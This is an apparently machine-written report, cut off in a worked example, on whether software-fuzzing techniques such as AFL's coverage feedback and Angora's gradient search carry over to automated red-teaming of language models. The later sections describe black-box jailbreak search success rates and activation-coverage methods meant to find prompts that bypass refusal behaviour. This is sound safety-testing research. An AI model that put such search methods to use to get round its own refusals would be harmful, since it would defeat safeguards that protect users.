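# Can gradient-guided, coverage-feedback fuzzing be used to red-team language models?

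## Background: how software is fuzzed and how language models are red-teamed

A fuzzer tests software by running a program on a very large number of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures such as crashes. Red-teaming a language model means searching, with permission, for inputs that make the model break its safety policy. In both cases there are too many possible inputs to try them all, and the tester needs a rule for deciding whether a run has failed. Two aids work well in fuzzers for ordinary programs. The first is coverage, a record of which parts of the program the inputs so far have exercised. The second is a gradient, used by the fuzzer Angora, which shows in which direction to change an input. It is an open question whether either aid helps to find inputs that make a language model produce harmful output.

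The word "fuzz" dates from 1990. Noise on telephone lines had been crashing Unix programs during remote logins, so Miller and colleagues deliberately fed random characters to 88 Unix utilities. Between 25 and 33% of the programs they tested crashed or hung (Ichikawa, 2026, *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*). Fuzzing is now routine. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs continuously on more than a thousand open-source projects. It has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

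### One turn of AFL's loop

Many current fuzzers descend from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. The user compiles the program with a few extra instructions that log each run and supplies one or more seeds, which are ordinary inputs such as a small valid image for an image viewer. AFL then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a seed from the pool of inputs it has kept, the seed corpus. Seeds that run fast and reach a lot of code get more turns.
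2. It mutates the seed. It may flip bits, add or subtract a small integer, write in a value that often causes trouble (0, or the largest integer the machine can hold), delete or copy a block, or splice two files together.
3. It runs the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, it saves the input and reports it.
5. If the program does not crash but the run did something new, it adds the input to the pool. Otherwise it throws the input away.

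AFL decides whether an input is new by counting the branches it takes. A program consists of basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run straight through, and a conditional statement determines which of two blocks runs next. AFL treats a branch as a pair, the block before the condition and the block after it, and counts how often each pair occurs in a run. Recording pairs lets it distinguish a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E from a run through A, B, D, C, E, though both visit the same blocks. It then sorts each count into one of eight ranges, which *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) lists as 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. An input is new if it takes a branch that no earlier input took, or if its count for a known branch falls in a range not yet seen for that branch. For example, an input counts as new if it takes a branch twice when earlier inputs took it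 only once, but not if it only raises a loop's count from 47 to 48.

This rule rewards inputs for novelty, regardless of how close they come to causing a crash, on the assumption that bugs sit in code that ordinary use seldom reaches. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, in *Registered Report* (2022), tested this choice by replacing parts of AFL one at a time. Scoring inputs by a fitness function alone brought no benefit, and novelty search remained the best method they found for deciding which inputs to keep.

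*Technical Details*, an old description of AFL still hosted by its successor, AFL++, illustrates the gain with a test on GNU patch, a tool that applies edits to text files. The only seed was a dummy text file that reached 163 branches. Blind mutation raised that to 265, keeping every input that reached a new branch raised it to 2,070, and adding the count ranges raised it to 2,597. This is one program, in a test from AFL's own documentation, so the gap may not be typical. The gain from adding count ranges looks especially fragile, because Fioraldi and colleagues found that plain branch coverage often did better than coverage with counts.

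The loop also needs the same input to take the same path through the program every time. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) calls this stability and advises testers to find and remove whatever disturbs it, such as timers, random numbers or memory left over from the previous run. Without stability, an input may seem to trigger a new path when something else caused the difference.

The remaining part is the oracle, which determines whether a run has failed. The simplest oracle counts a run as failed if the operating system kills the program. This adds almost no overhead but misses some bugs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an overflow that overwrites a pointer with another valid address, after which the program may run to the end and return a wrong result without crashing. Testers therefore compile in sanitizers, extra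 checks that stop the program when it does something illegal. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, for example, catches reads and writes outside the bounds of an array and the use of freed memory, and typically makes the program run at half speed. Anyone can then reproduce a failure by running the program again on the same input. Kilian and Ingram report a near-zero rate of false alarms for OSS-Fuzz, and contrast it with AI agents that scan source code and often report bugs that are not there.

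### Why random mutation stalls at a four-byte check

Suppose the program contains the line `if (x == 0xdeadbeef)`, where `x` is four bytes of the input. Only one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values passes the check, and any code behind it stays untested until the fuzzer finds that value. At a thousand runs a second, 4.3 billion random guesses take about fifty days, even if every mutation changes the right four bytes of the file.

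Coverage doesn't help here. An input with three of the four bytes right takes the same branch as an input with none right, so AFL discards it. Suppose instead that the program compared the bytes one at a time, in four nested conditions. The first correct byte would open a new branch, AFL would add the input to the pool, and the search for the second byte would start from there. Each byte would take about 256 guesses on average, so passing the whole check would take about a thousand. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that newer versions of AFL++ either split comparisons this way or trace which input bytes reach the comparison and copy the required value into them. Angora uses its gradient to address the same problem. Coverage therefore speeds up a search to the extent that reaching the failure takes intermediate steps and each step shows up separately in the coverage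 record.

Testers classify fuzzers by how much information about the program's run they use. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer such as AFL also records limited information about the run, usually coverage. A white-box fuzzer fully analyses the program's internals, typically by turning the conditions along a path into equations and solving them with a solver. A solver gets past the four-byte check at once, but the analysis is slow, so grey-box tools give up that precision to try many more inputs. Manès and colleagues note that the boundaries between the three are not always clear.

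### How a language model reads and writes text

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, stress that it determines how the data is represented before the model processes any of it. Many tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes and build longer tokens by merging shorter ones. The vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, has 248,320 entries, and a token of English text covers 4.35 bytes on average, according to *One Byte, One Token* (2026). Other recent vocabularies are similar in size. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, give 200,019 entries for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 196,608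 for their own model.

For anyone searching over inputs, these are large numbers. A fuzzer that changes one byte has 255 alternatives; a tester who changes one token of Qwen3.8's input has 248,319. Two tokens allow about 62 billion combinations, some fourteen times as many as the four bytes in the check above. (How many of those combinations would lead to a given output is a separate matter. In the program, exactly one value passed.)

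The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector of numbers. In Qwen3.8-27B each vector has 5,120 numbers, and the whole table holds about 1.27 billion. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous layer's output. The values computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

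At the top of the stack come the probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the system samples: it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply w₁, …, wₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product,

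P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Because the model samples each token, the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. A developer can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token, but chat services commonly sample. The user controls only part of the input, since the developer usually puts a system prompt, which sets the model's role and tone, before the user's message.

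Language models are trained in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text, harmful text included. Instruction tuning then trains it on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. A further stage, alignment, adjusts the model towards the behaviour its developer wants, and includes most of the training to refuse. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or have it produce several replies and reinforce the ones that decline. After this training, when the model receives a harmful request, tokens that open a refusal are very likely and tokens that open a compliant answer are unlikely, though seldom impossible. It is hard to tell from outside how far this behaviour extends beyond the training examples. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Jailbreak-Zero* that a model trained against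 a fixed list of harmful requests may refuse more of them only because it has memorised the list.

### Automated red-teaming

People can red-team a model by hand, by typing prompts and reading the replies. In automated red-teaming, a program searches for prompts that produce unsafe replies. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the program proposes a prompt t, the target model returns a reply LLM(t), and a judge returns 1 if the reply shows the unsafe behaviour b and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person but is usually another model. The attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which the search succeeds. Instead of a list of behaviours, the tester can give the judge a set of policies, each describing a whole class of violations. Hu and colleagues take their policies from Llama Guard, a scheme with 14 categories of unsafe content.

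Sampling makes "succeeds" less definite than it sounds. Hu and colleagues draw five replies to each prompt and count the prompt as successful only if the judge marks all five unsafe. A prompt that draws an unsafe reply half the time would pass that test in about 3% of attempts. Under a laxer rule, one unsafe reply out of five, it would pass in 97%. Two success rates are comparable only if the rules behind them are the same. (The judge can also be wrong, which is a separate problem.)

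Developers red-team their own models, and academic and independent researchers test them from outside. Hu's team combines the two groups, with members from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. The methods testers can use depend on their access to the model. Developers have white-box access, which means they hold the weights and can read every activation and compute gradients. Anyone has the same access to a model whose weights are public. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually have black-box access, which means they get only text back. Grey-box access would lie in between, for instance through a service that returned token probabilities or a summary of activations with each reply.

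Black-box search already finds many failures. Hu and colleagues had a second language model write the candidate prompts and used no internal signal from the target. On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful behaviours, they report success rates of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, as judged by GPT-4. Those targets date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, given these results, coverage feedback and gradients need to find failures sooner than black-box search does, or find failures it misses.

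Hu and colleagues also report a "coverage" score, but theirs is the share of policy-language combinations for which the search finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts within a fixed budget. It therefore reflects the kinds of harm the testers have found. In fuzzing, coverage measures which parts of the system the inputs have exercised, whether or not anything went wrong.

The table matches each part of software fuzzing with its counterpart in language-model red-teaming. Only the counterpart of a branch is disputed, so the table leaves that entry blank.

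| Fuzzing a program | Red-teaming a language model |
|---|---|
| Program | Model |
| Bytes | Tokens |
| Branch | ? |
| Crash | Harmful output |

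## How Angora reaches new code

AFL changes a file at random and keeps the result if it makes the program take a new branch. Angora, the fuzzer that Chen and Chen published in 2018, keeps most of AFL's loop, but it first picks a branch that no input has taken, then works out which bytes to change and in which direction. Chen and Chen wanted the precision of a white-box tool without its solver, because solvers can't handle many kinds of condition.

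### Choosing a branch and finding the bytes behind it

Whenever a run reaches a condition, it takes one branch and leaves the other untried. Angora keeps a table of these untried branches and stores with each one an input that reached the condition but took the other branch. This input is a good starting point because it already passes every earlier check, so only the outcome of the last condition has to change. In each round, Angora picks one entry from the table and alters the stored input until a run takes the untried branch or the budget runs out. If a new input reaches new code, Angora adds the untried branches along its path to the table.

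Angora also counts branches more finely than AFL. Different parts of a program often call the same function. In `file`, a Unix tool that identifies file types, several routines call `getu32`, which either swaps the byte order of a number or returns it unchanged, as the caller specifies. Suppose one run swaps on the first call but not the second, and a later run does the reverse. Both runs take the same two branches inside `getu32`, so AFL counts nothing new there in the later run. Angora identifies a branch by AFL's pair of blocks plus a hash of the chain of calls that led there, so it counts two new branches.

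A function that calls itself could produce a very large number of contexts, since each level of recursion would count as a new one. Chen and Chen avoid this by choosing a hash in which a repeated call cancels itself out, so such a function yields at most two contexts. Even so, the number of distinct branches rose by a factor of 2.2 to 7.2 on their eight test programs, and Angora's coverage table has 16 times as many entries as AFL's.

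Angora uses taint tracking to find which input bytes a condition depends on, so it knows which ones to change. The program labels each variable with the positions of the input bytes that contributed to its value, and merges the labels when it adds two variables. Tracking is slow, so Angora compiles the program twice, once with tracking and once without. It runs the tracking version once on each input it keeps and records which bytes flow into which condition. It then runs all the mutated copies of that input on the faster version.

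Chen and Chen's demonstration program reads a block of 1,024 bytes, then two four-byte integers, `i` and `j`, and tests whether `i*i - j*2 > 0`. Taint tracking shows that only the last eight of the 1,032 bytes affect this test. A fuzzer that changed single bytes at random would waste more than 99% of its attempts on the other 1,024.

### Turning a condition into a slope

A condition is either true or false, but the program evaluates it by comparing two numbers, and the gap between them shows how close the input came to satisfying it. Angora reads both numbers and combines them into a function f, chosen so that the condition holds once f is low enough.

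| Condition to satisfy | f | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| a < b | a − b | f < 0 |
| a > b | b − a | f < 0 |
| a == b | abs(a − b) | f = 0 |
| a != b | −abs(a − b) | f < 0 |

Here abs(a − b) means |a − b|, the distance between a and b. When a condition joins several tests with "and" or "or", Angora splits it into nested conditions and handles them one at a time.

Angora never has a formula for f. The function stands for everything the program computes between reading the input and reaching the condition, and the only way to evaluate it is to run the program. Angora therefore estimates the gradient by trial. It adds 1 to one input value, reruns the program and notes how much f changes, then does the same for the next value. With x for the list of input values and vₖ for a change of one unit in the k-th value, the estimate is

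∂f/∂xₖ ≈ (f(x + δvₖ) − f(x)) / δ, with δ = 1.

It then moves every value against its slope, replacing x by x − ε∇f, where ε is the step size.

Suppose the stored input has i = 3 and j = 10. Then i·i − 2j = −11, so the condition is false. The table gives f = 2j − i·i = 20 − 9 = 11, and the goal is f < 0.

- With i raised to 4, f = 20 − 16 = 4, a change of −7.
- With j raised to 11, f = 22 − 9 = 13, a change of +2.

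The estimated gradient is (−7, +2). One step of size 1 gives i = 3 + 7 = 10 and j = 10 − 2 = 8, and f becomes 16 − 100 = −84. The condition now holds and the program takes the new branch, after three reruns. Calculus would have given a slope of −6 for i, not −7, because f curves and 1 is not an infinitesimal step, but the estimate only has to point the right way. (This condition is easy in any case. Any negative j satisfies it, so random mutation would not need long either.)

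The gain is much larger on the four-byte check `x == 0xdeadbeef`, where a random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. f is the distance between x and the required value, and its slope is −1 or +1 everywhere except at the target, so Angora can use the slope to choose which way to move x but not how far. A search that doubles its step for as long as f keeps falling, and starts again from a step of 1 when it overshoots, would close any gap between two 32-bit numbers in at most about 600 runs.

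All this assumes that the four bytes of x behave as one number. If Angora treated each byte separately and added 1 to the most significant one, x would jump by 16,777,216, and the resulting change in f would be a poor estimate of the slope. So during taint tracking Angora also detects when the program reads two, four or eight neighbouring bytes into a single variable, and groups them. It infers whether the number is signed from the instructions that use it. Grouping also reduces the extra runs needed to compute the gradient in the example from eight, one per byte, to two, one each for i and j. If Angora infers the wrong type, the search takes longer but can still succeed.

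The search can also fail if adding 1 sends the program down a different path before it reaches the condition, so Angora can't measure f. Angora then tries subtracting 1, and if that fails too, it sets the slope to zero and leaves the value unchanged. If every slope is zero, f is flat around the current input, and Angora jumps to new random values. It does the same when the descent ends in a local minimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but does not satisfy the condition. Chen and Chen argue that local minima do less harm here than one might expect, since any negative value satisfies a goal such as f < 0 and the search can stop well before the lowest one. An equality test is harder to satisfy because f has to reach exactly zero.

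Some conditions depend on the length of the input, and the gradient gives no information about length. The demonstration program, for example, quits early if the file has fewer than 1,024 bytes. Making every input long would slow all the runs, so Angora tracks the calls that read from the file. When an unmet condition depends on how many bytes such a call returned, Angora extends the input until the call returns the full number requested. On the program `file`, Angora lengthened inputs 3,342 times in five hours, and 251 of the longer inputs led to new branches. Random lengthening produced about 79,000 longer inputs, of which 185 were useful.

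### Results on planted bugs and on real programs

Chen and Chen first tested Angora on LAVA-M, four small Unix utilities into which a tool called LAVA had automatically inserted bugs. When four bytes taken from the input match a bug's fixed "magic" value, the program prints that bug's number and crashes. Testers therefore know how many inserted bugs there are and which ones a fuzzer has found.

| Program | Listed bugs | AFL | Steelix | Angora |
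|---|---|---|---|---|
| `uniq` | 28 | 9 | 7 | 29 |
| `base64` | 44 | 0 | 43 | 48 |
| `md5sum` | 57 | 0 | 28 | 57 |
| `who` | 2,136 | 1 | 194 | 1,541 |

Steelix, the next best fuzzer overall, needs a random mutation to match one magic byte, then focuses its mutations on the neighbouring bytes. This fails when the program computes the compared value from the input instead of copying it. On some programs, Angora found more bugs than LAVA lists, because it triggered 103 injected bugs that LAVA's creators could not trigger. In `who`, it found its first thousand bugs in under five minutes. The Steelix figures come from five-hour runs on other machines, reported in the Steelix paper, but hardware is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in bugs found.

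With five hours on one processor core for each fuzzer, Angora produced more distinct crashes than AFL on five of eight real programs: 6 against 0 in `file`, 52 against 19 in `jhead`, 29 against 12 in `nm`, 40 against 4 in `objdump` and 48 against 6 in `size`. Neither fuzzer crashed the other three. Chen and Chen call these crashes bugs, which probably overstates the number of bugs. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* that a count of unique crashes can include the same flaw several times. The coverage figures don't have that problem. Angora covered 144% more branches than AFL in `jhead`, but only 6.3% more in `djpeg`.

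Chen and Chen also tested the parts of Angora separately. Angora found its 6 crashes in `file` when the branch count included calling context and none when it didn't, although line coverage fell only from 2,534 to 2,416 lines. This result comes from one program and a small number of crashes.

In a test of gradient descent, Angora started from inputs that AFL had generated and ran for two hours with each of three methods of changing the bytes: random mutation, copying magic values from the program into the input with random mutation as a fallback, and gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of conditions each method solved in five of the eight programs.

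| Program | Random | Magic bytes, then random | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 63.5 | 76.0 | 87.1 |
| `xmlwf` | 77.4 | 81.4 | 97.0 |
| `nm` | 57.5 | 66.4 | 80.2 |
| `objdump` | 47.0 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| `readpng` | 19.9 | 23.7 | 24.5 |

Gradient descent solved the most conditions on all eight programs. Its lead over magic bytes ranged from 15.6 percentage points on `xmlwf` to 0.8 on `readpng`, where all three methods left at least three quarters of the conditions unsolved. A likely reason is the PNG format, which compresses the image data and attaches a checksum to every block. If one byte of a block changes by 1, the checksum changes in a way that looks random, so the measured slope doesn't help choose the next step.

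Angora's extra machinery slows it somewhat, though less than the slowness of taint tracking would suggest. Angora ran 792 inputs a second on `file` against AFL's 971, and 2,649 against 2,684 on `jhead`. The largest slowdown was on `objdump`, at 1,192 against 1,882.

### How much the LAVA-M result is worth

Angora's most striking result, the 1,541 bugs it found in `who`, comes from a narrow test. When *SAVIOR* (2019) compared several fuzzers on LAVA-M, all of them reached the code around the injected bugs almost at once. They differed in whether they could then match a 32-bit value. So the benchmark tests much the same ability two thousand times, and coverage feedback has little effect on the results.

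A fuzzer can also match a constant with much less work. AFL accepts a dictionary, a list of values to write into its test files, and a short script can extract every constant from a compiled program. In *Of Bugs and Baselines*, moyix (2018), one of LAVA's creators, found that ordinary AFL with such a dictionary nearly solved three of the four programs in an hour each. On the fourth, `who`, it found 1,731 bugs in 24 hours with the help of two more techniques, one of which was splitting comparisons into smaller ones. Angora had found fewer bugs in `who`, but in 45 minutes. moyix concluded that the benchmark was too easy and called for a harder one.

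In the most thorough independent test, Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers, including Angora, on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest. The study used more than 80 years of processor time. In one part of it, AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. Bundt and colleagues advise against using LAVA-M in future evaluations.

Their results for Angora are mixed. Triggering one bug in the network tool `tcpdump` required three four-byte values x, y and z to satisfy xy − z = C for a fixed C. Angora took a median of about 100 seconds. QSYM, which passes hard conditions to a solver, took 7,961 seconds, and AFL took about three days even with a dictionary. Angora was built for this sort of condition, although the inputs show that several fuzzers simplified the problem by setting two of the values to 0 or 1. On four other programs Angora generated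 no new inputs, which Bundt and colleagues attribute to its taint tracker. QSYM found the most bugs in ten of the 16 contest programs, and Angora in two.

The programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported, and none of the eight fuzzers found any of them. This is partly because most of the bugs are only visible with AddressSanitizer, which the fuzzers ran without, and 17 others could only occur with command-line options that nobody had switched on. Distance from easily reached code also mattered. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs lay at most one branch away from code that fuzzers reach within an hour. In the database SQLite, by contrast, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the blocks that the inputs for known bugs pass through. A fuzzer that is good at solving single conditions must also reach the right ones, which LAVA-M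 does not test.

*Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023) reports that Finch, a later fuzzer, found 2,229 bugs in `who`, more than the official list contains. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, artificial bugs are often shallow and evaluators generally no longer recommend them. One replacement is *Magma* (2020), which uses real bugs in seven widely used programs and libraries. However, *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) argues that designers can overfit their tools to any of these fixed sets, including Magma. Angora's results on real programs therefore deserve more weight than its score on LAVA-M, even though its margins on real programs are smaller.

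### NEUZZ: taking the gradient from a neural network

Angora needs one extra run per value to compute its gradient. She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, tried to get the slopes for all bytes at once from a neural network that imitates the program. They ran AFL for an hour and trained the network on the resulting inputs to predict which branches each input takes. A program's behaviour jumps at every condition, but the network's output varies smoothly, so its gradient can be computed exactly and with little compute. NEUZZ picks a branch, ranks the input bytes by how strongly they affect the network's prediction for it, and mutates the highest-ranked bytes most. The technique is called neural program smoothing.

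She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ reached three times the branch coverage of the other fuzzers they ran and found 31 previously unknown bugs. On LAVA-M, it found 1,582 bugs in `who`, slightly more than Angora. The network contributed little to that last result, though, which came mostly from a change to the compilation step that made the program check each magic value one byte at a time. NEUZZ used the gradient to locate the first byte, then tried all 256 values for each of the four bytes, which takes at most 1,024 runs.

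Later tests of NEUZZ were less favourable. In *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured an average gain over AFL of 10.5% on 28 programs, though they counted branches in a different way, which they considered less prone to bias, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. They also point out that the network learns only from branches that some input has already taken. It can show which bytes affect a known branch, and changing those bytes may send the program the other way, but it has no examples of the branch that the fuzzer wants to reach. When Wu and colleagues prioritised unexplored branches and chose bytes with some randomness, coverage rose by 43.1% over NEUZZ. Angora had given untried branches a similar priority from the start, by keeping a table of them.

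In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) found that AFL beat NEUZZ on 20 of 23 targets, and that standard grey-box fuzzers almost always did better than fuzzers based on smoothing, even after the three had improved NEUZZ's implementation. NEUZZ's creators dispute this. In *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), they list several bugs in the re-examination, including errors in how it collected training data and results, and report that NEUZZ beat AFL on four programs after they fixed these bugs. They did not test NEUZZ against the newer AFL++.

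That exchange leaves it unclear whether NEUZZ beats AFL at all. Wu's team ran its own experiments before the disputed code appeared, but even its favourable result is far below a threefold gain. NEUZZ would be expected to gain less than Angora because Angora adds 1 and reruns the actual program, while NEUZZ relies on a model of the program that is least reliable for code that no input has reached.

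### Coverage and gradients in 2025 and 2026

Coverage feedback is still standard in fuzzing, but gradient descent has more alternatives. AFL++ gets past the most common hard condition, equality with a constant, without using a gradient. Gradient descent keeps an advantage where the program does arithmetic on the input before comparing it, as in the `tcpdump` bug, although solvers are an alternative there too.

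AI agents that write input generators now also challenge coverage feedback. An input generator is a small program that produces test inputs in a valid format, such as well-formed JavaScript for testing a JavaScript interpreter. Fuzzing often combines a simple generator with coverage feedback. The generator keeps the input well formed, and the fuzzer mutates the random bytes that determine the generator's choices. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 the source code of seven Java libraries and up to an hour to write a generator for each. A generator cost about $7.50 to $13 on average, depending on the set-up.

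The agents' generators reached significantly more branches than human-written ones on four of the seven libraries. Vikram then ran every generator twice, once with coverage feedback and once without it, drawing inputs at random. Feedback raised the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, and the gain was significant on all seven libraries. For the agents' generators, the average change ranged from −0.1% to +2.0%, depending on the set-up, and was never significant.

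The compression library in the set shows why coverage feedback helps most when the generator isn't already built to produce valid inputs. The library's human-written generator emits random bytes, and feedback raised its coverage by 229% as the fuzzer gradually discovered the header and tables that a BZip2 file needs. The agent had read the source code, so its generator wrote a valid header and tables every time, which left little for the fuzzer to discover.

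Coverage can still be useful, even for agents. They could run short fuzzing sessions while writing, inspect the results and revise, so they had some feedback at that stage. Reading the source also didn't always work. For a library that parses Java bytecode, all the agents' generators covered 54% less than the human-written one, because they assembled files byte by byte and overlooked the library's own tools for building them. The experiment measured branches reached, not bugs found.

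### Six conditions behind the method

Angora's method works because ordinary programs have six properties, several of which fail in some of the cases above.

1. **Branches can be counted.** A compiled program has a finite list of branches, and a run either takes a given branch or does not. Without calling context, a typical program shows between 2,000 and 10,000 of them, by an estimate from AFL's author that Chen and Chen cite. Adding context changes what goes on the list, but it remains a list.

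2. **Comparisons expose a distance.** The program has both numbers in hand before it compares them, so the fuzzer can see how far apart they are. If the program tests only a yes-or-no flag, f has two possible values and is flat almost everywhere.

3. **Few bytes matter to each condition.** In the demonstration program it was eight out of 1,032. If a condition depended on a thousand separate values, taint tracking would rule out little, and a single estimate of the gradient would take a thousand extra runs.

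4. **Adding 1 is a small step.** Raising i from 3 to 4 moved f from 11 to 4, and further steps in that direction kept lowering it. With a checksum, the effect of one step says nothing about the next.

5. **Runs are cheap and repeatable.** Angora managed roughly 800 to 2,900 runs a second in Chen and Chen's tests. It needs stability even more than AFL does, because otherwise a change in f might be noise and not the effect of the added 1.

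6. **A crash is unambiguous.** Nobody has to interpret it. Bugs that cause no crash are harder, as the ones that Bundt and colleagues failed to rediscover show, but sanitizers turn many of those into crashes too.

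## The view that coverage carries over: counting activations as branches

A language model has almost no branches for a fuzzer to count. Its code consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and the conditional statements around them depend largely on the sizes of the matrices, not on the content of the prompt. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that a neural network often runs the same lines of code and takes the same branches on quite different inputs. AFL would therefore keep the first prompt it tried and discard nearly all the others.

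Some software-testing researchers conclude that coverage is still the right idea, but that testers should measure it in the activations. A network's logic comes from training rather than from conditions a programmer wrote, and a tester can see it at work only in the values the network computes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares the neurons in a network to the statements in a program. Each neuron in a layer computes one number from the previous layer's output, much as a statement transforms the output of earlier statements and passes it on. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the next layer, so it resembles a block of code that did not run.

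Pei and colleagues compare a program that fails only on the input 0xdeadbeef to a network that sorts photos into cars and faces. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network classifies any photo that activates both as a car. Only a photo of something like a clown would expose the mistake, and a random test set would seldom include one.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an aligned language model has neurons that produce refusals, and that a successful attack bypasses them and activates others. If so, a prompt that activates unfamiliar neurons is worth keeping even if the model refuses it, because a variant may get through. For the same reason, AFL keeps files that don't crash the program. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues,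 2025), a survey of 89 papers, states the underlying assumption that greater coverage goes with a greater chance of uncovering errors.

### From single neurons to whole layers

DeepXplore introduced the simplest measure, neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered once its output has exceeded a threshold t on at least one input. For a set of inputs T and a set of neurons N,

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

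Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs always executed every line of code but never covered more than about a third of the neurons, and in three large image classifiers they covered less than 2%. Which neurons an image covered was also related to its content. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 of about 84 active neurons, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

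DeepXplore already combined coverage with a gradient. It altered an image to activate a neuron that no earlier image had activated and, at the same time, to make several networks trained for the same task disagree, with disagreement serving as the oracle. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14%, but the altered images were 7 to 30% further from the originals. Pei and colleagues count this greater distance as a gain in diversity, since many disagreements may share one cause. However, distance in pixels is weak evidence that the causes differ.

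Neuron coverage has two weaknesses as a guide for search. It can approach its maximum quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 random images covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons, so hardly any later input could count as new. Neuron coverage also ignores combinations of neurons. If earlier photos have activated the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron separately, the clown photo adds no coverage, even though coverage was measured to find inputs like it.

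In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed several alternatives. Researchers have since applied two of them to language models, and both use only the k most active neurons in each layer.

- **Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of all neurons that have been among the top k in their layer on at least one input.
- **Top-k patterns** are combinations. For each input, the tester writes down which neurons were in the top k in layer 1, layer 2 and so on, and the measure is the number of different lists.

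Counting patterns would register the clown, but in a large network it would also register almost every other input as new. Ma and colleagues found 76 different top-1 patterns when they ran 10,000 digit images through a network of 52 neurons, but 4,999 when they ran 5,000 photos through each of two much larger networks. A fuzzer that used this rule would keep nearly every input, so its pool would be no better than a random sample.

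Odena and Goodfellow saw the same danger in comparing raw activations, since two inputs almost never produce identical values. Their tool, TensorFuzz, therefore finds the stored set of activations nearest to a new input's activations and keeps the input only if the distance between them exceeds a chosen value L. Each kept input in effect starts a new cluster, and the number of clusters is the coverage score.

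One of their experiments was an early test of this report's question. They trained a small model to continue text in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time, and chose ten words that it should not write. TensorFuzz changed single characters of the opening text and measured coverage on the model's internal state after it had read that text. The experimenters reset the random seed before each continuation, so the same opening always gave the same result, which restored the stability that AFL needs. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to write six of the ten words, while random search got it to write one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they ran each method only once, on a model that had not been trained to refuse anything. Both methods also achieved a second goal, making the model repeat a word too often.

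Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, rejected the comparison between neurons and statements. A statement that does not run has no effect, but a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output, and the neurons in a layer tend to vary together. They proposed measuring how widely a layer's activations spread over the whole set of inputs. This is layer-wise covariance coverage. For a layer with m neurons it is

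(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, a number far from zero if they rise and fall together or in opposition. When i = j, it is the variance of a single neuron. The total for the network is the sum over its layers.

### The measures on four neurons

Suppose a model has one layer of four neurons, and a tester tries three prompts in turn. The numbers are invented.

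| Prompt | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake bread?" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "What is the way to bake a loaf?" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Translate this letter into French." | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

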